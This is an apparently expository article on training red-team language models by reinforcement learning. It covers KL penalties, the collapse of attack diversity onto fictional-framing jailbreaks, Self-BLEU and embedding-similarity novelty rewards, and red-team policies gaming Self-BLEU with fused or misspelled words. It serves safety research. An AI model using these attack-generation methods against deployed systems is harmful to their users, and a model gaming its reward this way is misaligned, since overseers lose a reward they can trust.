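# Self-BLEU, embedding similarity and the entropy bonus in reinforcement-learning red-teaming

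## How a red-team model is trained, and why it repeats itself

Red-teaming a language model means looking for prompts that make it respond badly, for instance with insults or somebody's private data, so that its developers can fix the problem before the public encounters it. People first wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do, but this is slow and expensive. Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write the prompts. Developers often train this second model by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned a high reward.

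A red-team model rewarded only for successful attacks tends to find a few prompts that work and then write little else, which leaves most of the target's faults undiscovered. To counter this, developers have added terms to the reward. Some lower the reward for prompts that resemble earlier ones, measuring resemblance by shared word sequences (Self-BLEU) or by closeness of meaning (embedding similarity). Another, the entropy bonus, rewards the model for keeping its output random. All of these terms modify the same basic training procedure, and how well they work depends on why that procedure makes the model repeat itself.

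### The training loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure, which uses two language models and a classifier. The *red-team model* writes prompts, called *test cases*, for the *target model*, which is the one under test. The classifier, or another language model acting as a judge, rates how unwanted the target's response is. This rating is the *success score*.

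1. The red-team model receives an input, $z$, and continues it with a test case, $x$. Perez and colleagues used the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone, so that the continuation would be a question.
2. The target model answers $x$ with a response, $y$.
3. The classifier assigns $y$ a success score, $R(y)$.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights of the red-team model slightly, so that test cases with high scores become more probable and test cases with low scores less so.

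The adjusted model then writes a new batch, and the loop repeats. The loop doesn't need access to the internals of the target model or the classifier, so it also works on a system that the tester can only query.

Step 4 uses a policy gradient. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the red-team model seen as a probability distribution: $\pi(x \mid z)$ is the probability that it writes $x$ after the input $z$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$. For a whole test case it is

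$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid z)$ is the direction that makes $x$ more probable, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average over the batch. The *advantage*, $\hat A$, is the score of $x$ minus the score expected under the policy. Training raises the probability of $x$ when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

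Two algorithms dominate the work on red-teaming. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, makes several updates from each batch and removes the incentive to change any output's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20 per cent, before fresh data arrive. It usually estimates the expected score with a second neural network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It draws a group of outputs for the same input and compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

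$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO needs many samples per input because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for that input. For example, if 4 of 16 test cases succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure one of about −0.58. If 15 of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of only about 0.26, while the one failure has about −3.87. Late in training, when most test cases succeed, GRPO therefore works mostly by making the remaining failures less likely. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

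### The basic objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the goal of this training as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid z)\big)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{D},\; x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z),\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x).$$

The part to the right gives the order of the draws. An input $z$ comes from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the policy $\pi$ generates the test case $x$, and the target model $p$ produces the response $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws, and $R(y)$ is the success score. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a fixed language model, usually the red-team model as it was before training. The number $\beta$ is the weight of the second term, the *KL penalty*.

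KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x \mid z) \log \frac{\pi(x \mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid z)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to texts, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on texts that are rare under the reference model. Any decent language model gives gibberish a very low probability, so the penalty keeps test cases close to natural language. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), while GRPO adds it directly to the quantity the optimiser minimises.

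Perez and colleagues also added the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward output. In their experiments, the red-team model and the target chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the classifier detected offensive replies. The loss gave the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$ and the reinforcement-learning term a weight of $1-\alpha$. To show the penalty's effect, the table compares three values of $\alpha$ with the same red-team model before any training and after supervised fine-tuning on its own successful questions. A higher Self-BLEU means more repetition, and the last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

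| Red-team model | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.40$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.30$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

At the weakest penalty, 78 per cent of the policy's test cases contained the word "invisible", in variations on the question of what a person would do if nobody could see them. The repetition set in abruptly as the penalty weakened. At $\alpha = 0.40$ the policy was about as varied as the supervised one, but at $\alpha = 0.35$ the success rate had doubled, the share of unique sequences had fallen by almost half, and the policy mostly repeated itself.

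Hong and colleagues later asked whether a better choice of $\beta$ would give both success and variety. Using several values of $\beta$, they trained a small model, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, to continue film reviews so that the target would respond with toxic text. A higher $\beta$ gave more varied test cases but fewer toxic responses, and no value did well on both. They argue that this is because a strong penalty makes the policy imitate the reference model, which may be bad at red-teaming.

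### Why success alone narrows the policy

*Success-only training* is reinforcement learning on the success score, perhaps with a KL penalty, but without any term for diversity. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. Write $V(x)$ for the average success score of test case $x$ over the responses that the target might give. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_x \pi(x \mid z)\, V(x),$$

which is a weighted average of the values $V(x)$ with the policy's probabilities as weights. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member. If one test case has the highest value, the only way to reach the maximum is to write that test case every time, and a rival that succeeds 89 per cent of the time is worth dropping for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

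With ties the argument is weaker. If two test cases share the highest value, the objective is indifferent between writing one of them always and alternating between them, so narrowness is permitted but not required. The learning process tips the balance. Take the simplest possible policy, which stores one adjustable number per test case and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each, then divide by the total). The gradient for the number belonging to $x$ works out as

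$$\pi(x)\,\big(V(x) - \bar V\big),$$

where $\bar V$ is the policy's current average score. The factor $\pi(x)$ means that common test cases move faster than rare ones.

Suppose three harmless questions stand in for test cases. "What would you do with a day off?" and "What would you cook for a friend?" both score 0.8, and "What time is it?" scores 0.2. The policy currently writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so its average score is 0.56. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the day-off question and 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 for the cooking question. The day-off question gains five times as fast only because it started with a higher probability. By the time the time question has disappeared, the day-off question's lead over the cooking question has grown well past five to one, and nothing restores the cooking question's probability afterwards. This arithmetic is only a sketch, because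 a real language model shares its weights across all outputs and learns from small random samples. But sampling adds a bias in the same direction, because a test case that the policy never writes never receives a score.

The KL penalty weakens this tendency to repeat but does not reverse it. With the penalty, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model and keeps some probability on everything the reference model can write. A policy that has collapsed completely and writes only one test case $x$ has a KL divergence of exactly $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid z)$. If the reference model would write $x$ once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.14 on a success score that runs from 0 to 1. If the collapse raises the success rate from 20 to 90 per cent, the gain of 0.7 more than offsets the penalty.

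Hong and colleagues list a separate cause, which is that the objective does not take into account the history of test cases the policy has already written. The success score depends on the response, and the penalty depends on the reference model, so the thousandth copy of a successful test case receives the same reward as the first. A policy can therefore remain stochastic and still keep repeating a handful of old successes.

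### Measuring the decline

For some years, the evidence of narrowing came mostly from side observations in papers on other subjects. More direct measurements date from 2026. In June, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described AdvGRPO, which trains a red-team model and a target model in alternation so that each adapts to the other. The red-team models became very effective, but they also collapsed onto a narrow set of framings.

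In the study's closest examination of this repetition, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote eight test cases for each harmful request in a held-out set, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the target. The success rate was 83.9 per cent, and almost all the test cases presented the request as part of planning a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by making the model's individual word choices more random. An entropy bonus lowered Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1) but cut the success rate to 73.4 per cent, and when they read the results, they judged the new framings to be only superficially different. A second technique, which balances the updates that raise and lower randomness, left both success and variety about the same as before. They attribute the repetition to the reward, which favours whatever framing works reliably and provides no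 gradient towards an alternative. The reward in AdvGRPO included a rating of each test case for coherence and faithfulness to the request, but nothing for novelty.

Target models trained against these red-team models still gave harmful responses to about a quarter of a standard collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, compared with 10 per cent for models trained with a rival method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training against such a narrow range of attacks had left the targets unprepared for others, though they did not test that explanation.

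Two studies from November 2026 followed this up. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the effect with openly available models and a criterion fixed in advance. The red-team model was again the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the target was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the target's response harmful and 0 otherwise. Each round included two GRPO updates of the red-team model. Before each one, the model wrote 16 test cases for each of 96 *behaviours*, the kinds of misconduct it was meant to elicit. The target then received an update that taught it to refuse the test cases that had worked. Tava ran the whole procedure three times, with 12 rounds and therefore 24 red-team updates in each run.

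The measure of diversity compares the trained red-team model with its untrained self. After each update the model wrote eight test cases for each of 26 behaviours outside the training set. An encoder turned every test case into a vector, and for each behaviour $b$ Tava took the mean cosine distance $d_b$ (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) over all pairs of test cases. The retention after $u$ updates is

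$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where ADR stands for attack diversity retention and $d_b(0)$ belongs to the untrained model. A retention of 1 means that the test cases for a behaviour are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

After 24 updates, retention had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, while success had risen. Before training, the first test case for a behaviour worked for 4 per cent of behaviours in one run and for none in the other two. At the end, it worked for 85, 58 and 77 per cent. These rates come from the original, untrained target, so they do not reflect any weakening of the target during training.

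Retention rose before it fell in the first two runs. In the first it jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in the second it reached 1.66 after two. Only the third run began near 1 and went down from there. After four rounds, the first run had a retention of 1.08 and a much more successful model, so someone who measured it only then might have concluded that success-only training does not harm diversity.

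It is harder to say how much variety was lost, because test cases grew to as much as twice their original length during training, and longer texts lie closer together under this encoder even before training. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. That is still a loss, but the uncertainty intervals no longer lay wholly below the 0.75 line. Tava also ended training earlier than planned, partly because of budget, after seeing that all three runs had dropped below the line, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Near-duplicates rose from under 5 per cent of test cases to between 13 and 21 per cent, so most test cases were still far from being copies of one another.

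Automatically sorting the successful test cases into seven strategies gives some idea of what changed. Hypothetical and fictional framings made up 14 per cent of successes in the first three updates and 63 per cent in the last three, which matches the thrillers and crime novels in AdvGRPO. The first run ended with 79 per cent of its successes in that strategy. The third run ended with a fairly even mix of four strategies, but its retention was the same as the first run's. So a model can keep using several strategies while its test cases within each one grow more alike.

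### Where the narrowing begins

The first study had no comparison group, so it left open whether updating the target caused the repetition. A target that keeps learning to refuse attacks that worked before might leave the red-team model with fewer and fewer that still work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this with three new runs: one in which the target received updates as before, one in which it stayed frozen, and one in which the red-team model learned at half the usual rate.

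| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful test cases after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful test cases after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The run with the frozen target narrowed first, which suggests that the moving target did not cause the narrowing. Retention fell below 0.75 after 10 updates with the frozen target, compared with 16 for the co-trained target, and was nearly the same in both runs by the end. Updating the target seems to have delayed the decline by about six updates. The slower learning rate delayed it further, but that model was also much less successful for most of the run. Its retention was 0.995 after 12 updates largely because it had not yet learned much.

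Tava then matched each new test case to the most similar one that the model had written for the same behaviour in the previous iteration. New test cases succeeded more often when the earlier one had succeeded, by 13.3 percentage points with the co-trained target, 13.5 with the frozen target and 13.8 at the half learning rate. Over the second half of training, the gaps were 10.4, 11.0 and 14.3 points. Updating the target between iterations made no clear difference. Since test cases that resembled earlier successes did better throughout training, a training method that rewards success will also reward that resemblance.

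In the run with the co-trained target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16 per cent of training test cases around the middle of the first twelve updates, and in 83 to 88 per cent over the last four. Late in the run, test cases with that opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time. The policy had almost stopped writing any others, although those still succeeded 52 per cent of the time. This follows from the GRPO formula, because in a group whose average is about 0.6, a kind of test case that succeeds half the time has a negative advantage on average, and training makes it rarer. Tava recorded positive advantages for the common opening at first, but once it was dominant, its average was near zero and the alternatives had negative advantages.

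The study also considered more mundane explanations. Each update uses only a random selection of test cases, but Tava found that the selection was as diverse as the full set. Some single updates were very large, but the run at half the learning rate had none in its first 19 updates and still narrowed. Length explained part of the decline. The remaining explanation was the effect of the success score, through the advantage, on the next batch of test cases, which is consistent with the argument from the objective.

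That conclusion is plausible but unproven. Each condition had a single run, and the runs with co-trained and frozen targets differed in retention by 0.16 at the second iteration, even though their set-up was identical up to that point. Nobody tested whether diversity would recover under a different reward. Tava also did not measure whether an update raises the probability of the test cases it rewarded, and in the three older runs, strategies that were over-represented among successes did not reliably become more common in the next iteration. The advantage of earlier successes may even come from the classifier, which could be biased toward certain responses, since no person checked its classifications.

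Besides measuring distances between the encoder's vectors, the Tava study compared the sets of three-word sequences in test cases for the same behaviour. Two test cases shared hardly any of these sequences at the start or end of training. The distance between the sets stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its initial value in every run, while the distance between the vectors fell by as much as half. Comparing the wording of test cases in pairs would therefore have revealed almost nothing to penalise except the shared opening.

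## Self-BLEU: penalising repeated wording

Self-BLEU measures how much of a text's wording occurs in other texts from the same generator. In its original form, it compares each text with all the others at once, so it can detect repetition spread over many texts, which a pairwise comparison like Tava's would miss. Self-BLEU is adapted from BLEU, a measure for grading machine translation, and several of its oddities come from BLEU.

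### BLEU

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the measure to compare a machine's translation, the *candidate*, with one or more human translations of the same sentence, the *references*. It counts *n-grams*, sequences of $n$ consecutive words. "Rice" is a 1-gram and "to cook rice" is a 3-gram.

The basic quantity is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A simple count would give full marks to the candidate "rice rice rice" if a reference were "tell me how to cook rice", because every word of the candidate occurs there. BLEU therefore *clips* the count. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often, so "rice rice rice" scores 1/3. For a candidate $x$ and a set of references $\mathcal{X}$, the clipped precision is

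$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_x(g),\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{X}} c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_x(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of the candidate, and $c_x(g)$ and $c_r(g)$ are the numbers of times that $g$ occurs in the candidate and in the reference $r$.

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since a translation consisting of one correct word has a precision of 1. The *brevity penalty* corrects for this. If the candidate has $c$ words and the reference closest to it in length has $\ell$ words, then

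$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge \ell, \\ e^{\,1-\ell/c} & \text{if } c < \ell. \end{cases}$$

BLEU multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions up to some size $N$, usually 4:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right).$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the mean is geometric, a single zero precision makes the whole score zero, which often happens with short sentences. Many implementations avoid this by *smoothing*, which replaces the zero precision with a small positive number.

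Suppose the candidate is "what is the best way to cook rice", and the references are "what is the best way to cook pasta" and "tell me how to cook rice". All eight words of the candidate occur in the references. So do all seven 2-grams and all six 3-grams, because the second reference contains "cook rice" and "to cook rice". Only one of the five 4-grams, "way to cook rice", is missing. The precisions are 8/8, 7/7, 6/6 and 4/5, the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU is $0.8^{1/4}$, or about 0.95. A paraphrase such as "any tips for boiling basmati" shares no words with either reference and scores zero, or close to zero with smoothing.

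### Scoring a finished set

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for benchmarking text generators, replaced the human references with the generator's own output. Each text in a set $S$ takes a turn as the candidate while the rest serve as references, and Self-BLEU is the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BLEU}\big(s,\ S \setminus \{s\}\big).$$

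Of the three cooking sentences, the question about rice scores 0.95, the question about pasta scores 0.84, and "tell me how to cook rice" scores 0 because it shares no 4-gram with the others. The Self-BLEU of the set is the average of these scores, 0.60.

Other researchers have used the same name for a different calculation. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) describes Self-BLEU as the similarity between all pairs of texts. In the cooking example, the rice question scores 0.84 against the pasta question and 0 against the other sentence, so its pairwise average is 0.42, compared with 0.95 when the references are pooled. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) labels the measure "average pairwise BLEU" but prints the formula with pooled references.

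Self-BLEU has no standard implementation, and versions differ greatly between papers, according to *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025). The original code may include each sentence among its own references, which would raise the scores. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes removing duplicate strings before the calculation, so exact repeats don't count. Self-BLEU values from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same procedure.

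Self-BLEU also depends on the size of the set, since more references give each sentence more chances of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues did not make clear how many sentences they compared, and scores each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999. Hong and colleagues evaluated their red-team models on 100 random subsets of 100 successful test cases each and averaged the results, so that a method with more successes would not look more repetitive merely because its set was larger.

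### Scoring one new test case

A reward has to assess a single test case at the moment the policy writes it. In curiosity-driven red-teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, the references are all the test cases that the policy has written so far during training. This *history*, $\mathcal{X}$, grows throughout the run. They define the novelty reward as

$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K} \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x, n),$$

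where $K$ is the number of n-gram sizes. The minus sign turns similarity into a penalty, and in their experiments adding this term raised diversity of both wording and meaning.

This reward depends on the order in which test cases appear, unlike the score for a finished set. If the policy writes the pasta question first, then "tell me how to cook rice" and finally the rice question, the BLEU scores are 0, 0 and 0.95. The third sentence receives the whole penalty, although the first contributes just as much to the resemblance. The reward for a repeated sentence also falls each time the policy writes it, until the penalty reaches its maximum. In success-only training, the reward doesn't depend on what the policy has already written.

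An implementation has to score each test case before storing it. Otherwise, every test case would match itself perfectly and receive the same reward. If the program scores a whole batch before storing any of it, it does not penalise duplicates within that batch, only repeats in later batches.

The strength of the penalty is unclear because Hong and colleagues describe it in the text as an average over n-gram sizes, but their equation adds the scores without dividing by $K$. Their formula for the diversity of a finished set has the same discrepancy. It uses n-gram sizes from 2 to 5, so the four scores can add up to 4, whereas their average can't exceed 1.

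If the score for size $n$ is BLEU with all n-grams up to that size, as is conventional, the rice question scores 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.90 for sizes 2 to 5. The average is 0.96 and the sum is 3.85. Hong and colleagues gave the Self-BLEU term a weight of 1, so if this near-repeat succeeds with a score of 1, the total is 0.04 with the average and −2.85 with the sum (leaving out the other terms of the reward). A test case that fails completely but shares nothing with the history gets 0 in both cases. A successful near-repeat is therefore worth about the same as a failed but novel test case with the average, and far less with the sum.

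They probably meant the average. They explain that a weight of 1 works well because the term ranges from 0 to 1, as the success score does, and a sum would not have that range. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later red-teaming method that keeps this reward, divides by the number of sizes. With four sizes and the published weight, the printed equation would make the penalty four times as strong as the average would.

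### What happens as the history grows

BLEU matches each n-gram against whichever reference contains it, so an exact copy of an old test case scores 1 however many other test cases the history holds. Zhao and colleagues think this flexibility is why the n-gram reward keeps encouraging new test cases as training goes on.

But the same rule also penalises sentences that are not repeats. Adding "the quickest way to cook rice" to the history in the example supplies the missing 4-gram, "way to cook rice", and raises the rice question's score from 0.95 to 1. The new question now gets the same score as an exact copy, because every piece of it occurs somewhere in the history. The number of times a piece occurs there makes no difference, so a phrase that the policy used once, long ago, is penalised as much as one that opens half of its test cases.

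Self-BLEU approaches its maximum of 1 sooner with short n-grams. Zhu and colleagues compared six generators trained on image captions. Their Self-BLEU scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 with n-grams of up to two words, and from 0.41 to 0.78 with n-grams of up to five. Nearly every pair of words in one caption also occurred in another, so the short n-grams barely distinguished a varied generator from a repetitive one.

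In reinforcement learning, a penalty that is the same for every test case cancels out of the advantage. Once 1-grams and 2-grams match in almost every test case, only longer n-grams still influence what the policy learns. Including the short ones in the average then reduces the effective weight of the Self-BLEU term, even if its nominal weight stays the same.

### Cost, windows and samples

Self-BLEU compares every text with every other, so the time it takes grows with the square of the number of texts. This makes it intractable for large collections, according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021). Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and related pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions, and left them out of that part of their study. Red-teaming runs can be larger. Hong and colleagues generated 100,000 test cases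 per run in one task and 40,000 in another, while Zhao and colleagues generated 256 in each of 2,000 steps, or 512,000 in all. Checking each of those 512,000 against all the earlier ones would take about 131 billion comparisons.

With pooled references, the formula for $p_n$ uses only the highest count of each n-gram in any single reference, so a program can keep those counts in a lookup table and update them after each batch. The time to score a new test case then depends mainly on its length, although the table takes up more memory as new n-grams appear. This doesn't work for the pairwise version, which computes a separate score against each old test case.

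A designer can also limit the history to a recent window or a random sample. Both reduce computation and delay the saturation of short n-grams. If the window covers the last 10,000 test cases, the policy receives no penalty for returning to a phrasing it abandoned 10,000 test cases ago, so it could in principle cycle through a few phrasings indefinitely. A random sample of 1,000 from a history of 100,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including any particular old test case, so a single repeat will usually go unpenalised. However, the sample will almost certainly contain a phrase that occurs in 1 per cent of the history, so the policy will still be penalised for phrases it uses often.

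### Hard cases

The table shows scores for a history that contains only the sentence "what is the best way to cook rice". The scores use n-grams of up to four words, without smoothing.

| New test case | What changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| what is the best way to cook rice | nothing | 1.00 |
| what is the best way to cook pasta | a different food | 0.84 |
| the best way to cook rice | two words removed | 0.72 |
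| to cook rice what is the best way | clauses reordered | 0.69 |
| what is the best method to cook rice | one synonym | 0.50 |
| what is the best way to cook rice my grandmother visits on sunday and hates lumps | eight words added | 0.44 |
| what is thebest way tocook rice | two spaces removed | 0.00 |
| any tips for boiling basmati | a paraphrase | 0.00 |
| xq zrv plok wubb tren | random letters | 0.00 |

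Self-BLEU can treat a synonym as more novel than a new subject. Replacing "way" with "method" keeps the meaning but lowers the score to 0.50, while changing the food to "pasta" lowers it only to 0.84. This is because "method" is in the middle of the sentence and breaks four of the five 4-grams, while "pasta" is at the end and breaks only one.

The effect of the fused words depends on *tokenisation*, how a program divides text into units. If it splits text at spaces, "thebest" is a new word, and two missing spaces are enough to give an otherwise exact copy the maximum novelty reward. Misspellings have the same effect. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes computing Self-BLEU on its language model's tokens instead of on words, because text sampled at high randomness contained non-words that spaces did not always separate. Smaller units would recover some of the overlap between "thebest"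 and "the best", but probably not all, because a misspelling can also change how the tokeniser divides the rest of the word.

Random letters score zero for a similar reason, so Self-BLEU only works as a reward alongside something that keeps the text natural. The KL penalty partly does this. In their instruction-following experiments, Hong and colleagues also subtracted a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the test case was gibberish.

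The pressure towards odd text should increase during training. As the history fills with ordinary phrases, the Self-BLEU score of an ordinary new sentence rises, but a newly invented word still matches nothing. The examples of curiosity-driven red-teaming that Zhao and colleagues print include words run together or joined by hyphens, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit this.

Length also affects the score. Padding a repeated question with eight unrelated words lowers its score to 0.44, because the new words enlarge the denominator of every precision. Cutting the question short triggers the brevity penalty, so the fragment scores 0.72 even though all its n-grams match. This penalty mostly disappears in a long history, which will usually contain a reference about as long as the fragment.

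On ordinary text, Self-BLEU depends less on length than many alternatives do. Shaib and colleagues compared diversity scores for news summaries by six language models and found that scores based on the share of unique words correlated strongly with length, while Self-BLEU correlated only weakly. They still recommend always reporting length beside the score. Test cases can change considerably in length during training. Zhao and colleagues' test cases became shorter, while Tava's became up to twice as long.

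### Agreement with human judgement

The cases in the table are invented, so they don't show how often such failures matter in practice. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, examined this with two tests of diversity measures. In the first, language models wrote sets of ten responses to the same context at different *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the word choices are. A good measure should rise with the temperature. In the second, crowd workers wrote five responses that differed in content as much as possible, then rephrased one of them five times, keeping its meaning. A good measure should give the original five a higher score than the rephrasings.

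Tevet and Berant did this for story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word prompts. They tested two n-gram measures and the average rating from ten people. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the temperature or with the intended diversity of content, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | Stories | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
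| **Temperature** | | | |
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| n-gram cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| **Content** | | | |
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| n-gram cosine similarity | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The n-gram measures tracked temperature better than people did, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. People did better on content. Their ratings sorted 81 to 95 per cent of the sets correctly with the best possible cut-off, compared with 67 to 77 per cent for the share of unique n-grams.

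They then built a harder collection of 3,000 sets, chosen so that the share of unique n-grams had no correlation with content. The other n-gram measure's correlation fell to between 0.04 and 0.22. People's ratings of a sample of these sets still had correlations between 0.70 and 0.84, so readers could see the difference in content.

These tests did not include Self-BLEU. It relies on the same kind of matching, so it very likely has the same weakness, but the tests used sets of five or ten responses to one context, which are very different from a history of 100,000 test cases. The workers in the content test were told to vary their wording even when the meaning stayed the same. That may seem unfair, but it makes the test more relevant to red-teaming, because a policy with a Self-BLEU penalty has much the same task. Once it has a test case that succeeds, it gets more reward for changing the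 words than for repeating them.

More recent work has not changed this assessment. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, concludes that measures based on word overlap have generally not correlated strongly with human judgement since they were introduced, and that they can give a paraphrase a low score even though it means the same thing. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting Self-BLEU because it correlates only weakly with other measures of repetition and so adds information, but they did not compare any of the measures with human judgements of diversity.

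Tevet and Berant also observe that it is almost impossible to vary content without varying form. So in a small set of texts, a high Self-BLEU is good evidence that the content is repetitive too, but a low Self-BLEU may only mean that the generator has worded the same question in many ways.

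## Embedding similarity: penalising repeated meaning

"What is the best way to cook rice" and "any tips for boiling basmati" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so a policy with only a Self-BLEU penalty could generate both without being penalised for the second. Designers add embedding similarity to catch such paraphrases by comparing the vectors that a neural network assigns to the texts. How well it works depends on the network, which texts are compared, and how the reward combines thousands of comparisons into one number.

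### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A *sentence encoder* is a neural network that turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers, its *embedding* $\phi(x)$. A typical encoder computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding text into account, and averages these vectors. It is trained to give sentences with related meanings embeddings that point in similar directions, and to push the embeddings of unrelated sentences apart. DiveR-CT uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, openly available encoder that represents every text by 384 numbers.

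The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and $\|\phi(x)\|$ is the length of the vector $\phi(x)$. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and it stays 0.96 if one of them doubles in length.

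Hong and colleagues chose this measure because earlier work found that it correlates with similarity of meaning. They also cite Tevet and Berant's tests as evidence that encoders detect differences in meaning that n-gram measures miss.

### The reward as printed and as intended

The second novelty reward in curiosity-driven red-teaming compares a new test case with every earlier one. If the history holds the test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the printed formula of Hong and colleagues amounts to

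$$B_{\text{Cos}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)}{\big(\|\phi(x_i)\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\big)^2}.$$

This differs from cosine similarity in two ways. First, it squares the vectors' lengths. If the encoder scales all its vectors to length 1, as many do, this changes nothing. Otherwise it distorts the score. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would get 24/625, or about 0.04, and a test case could look more novel just because its vector is longer.

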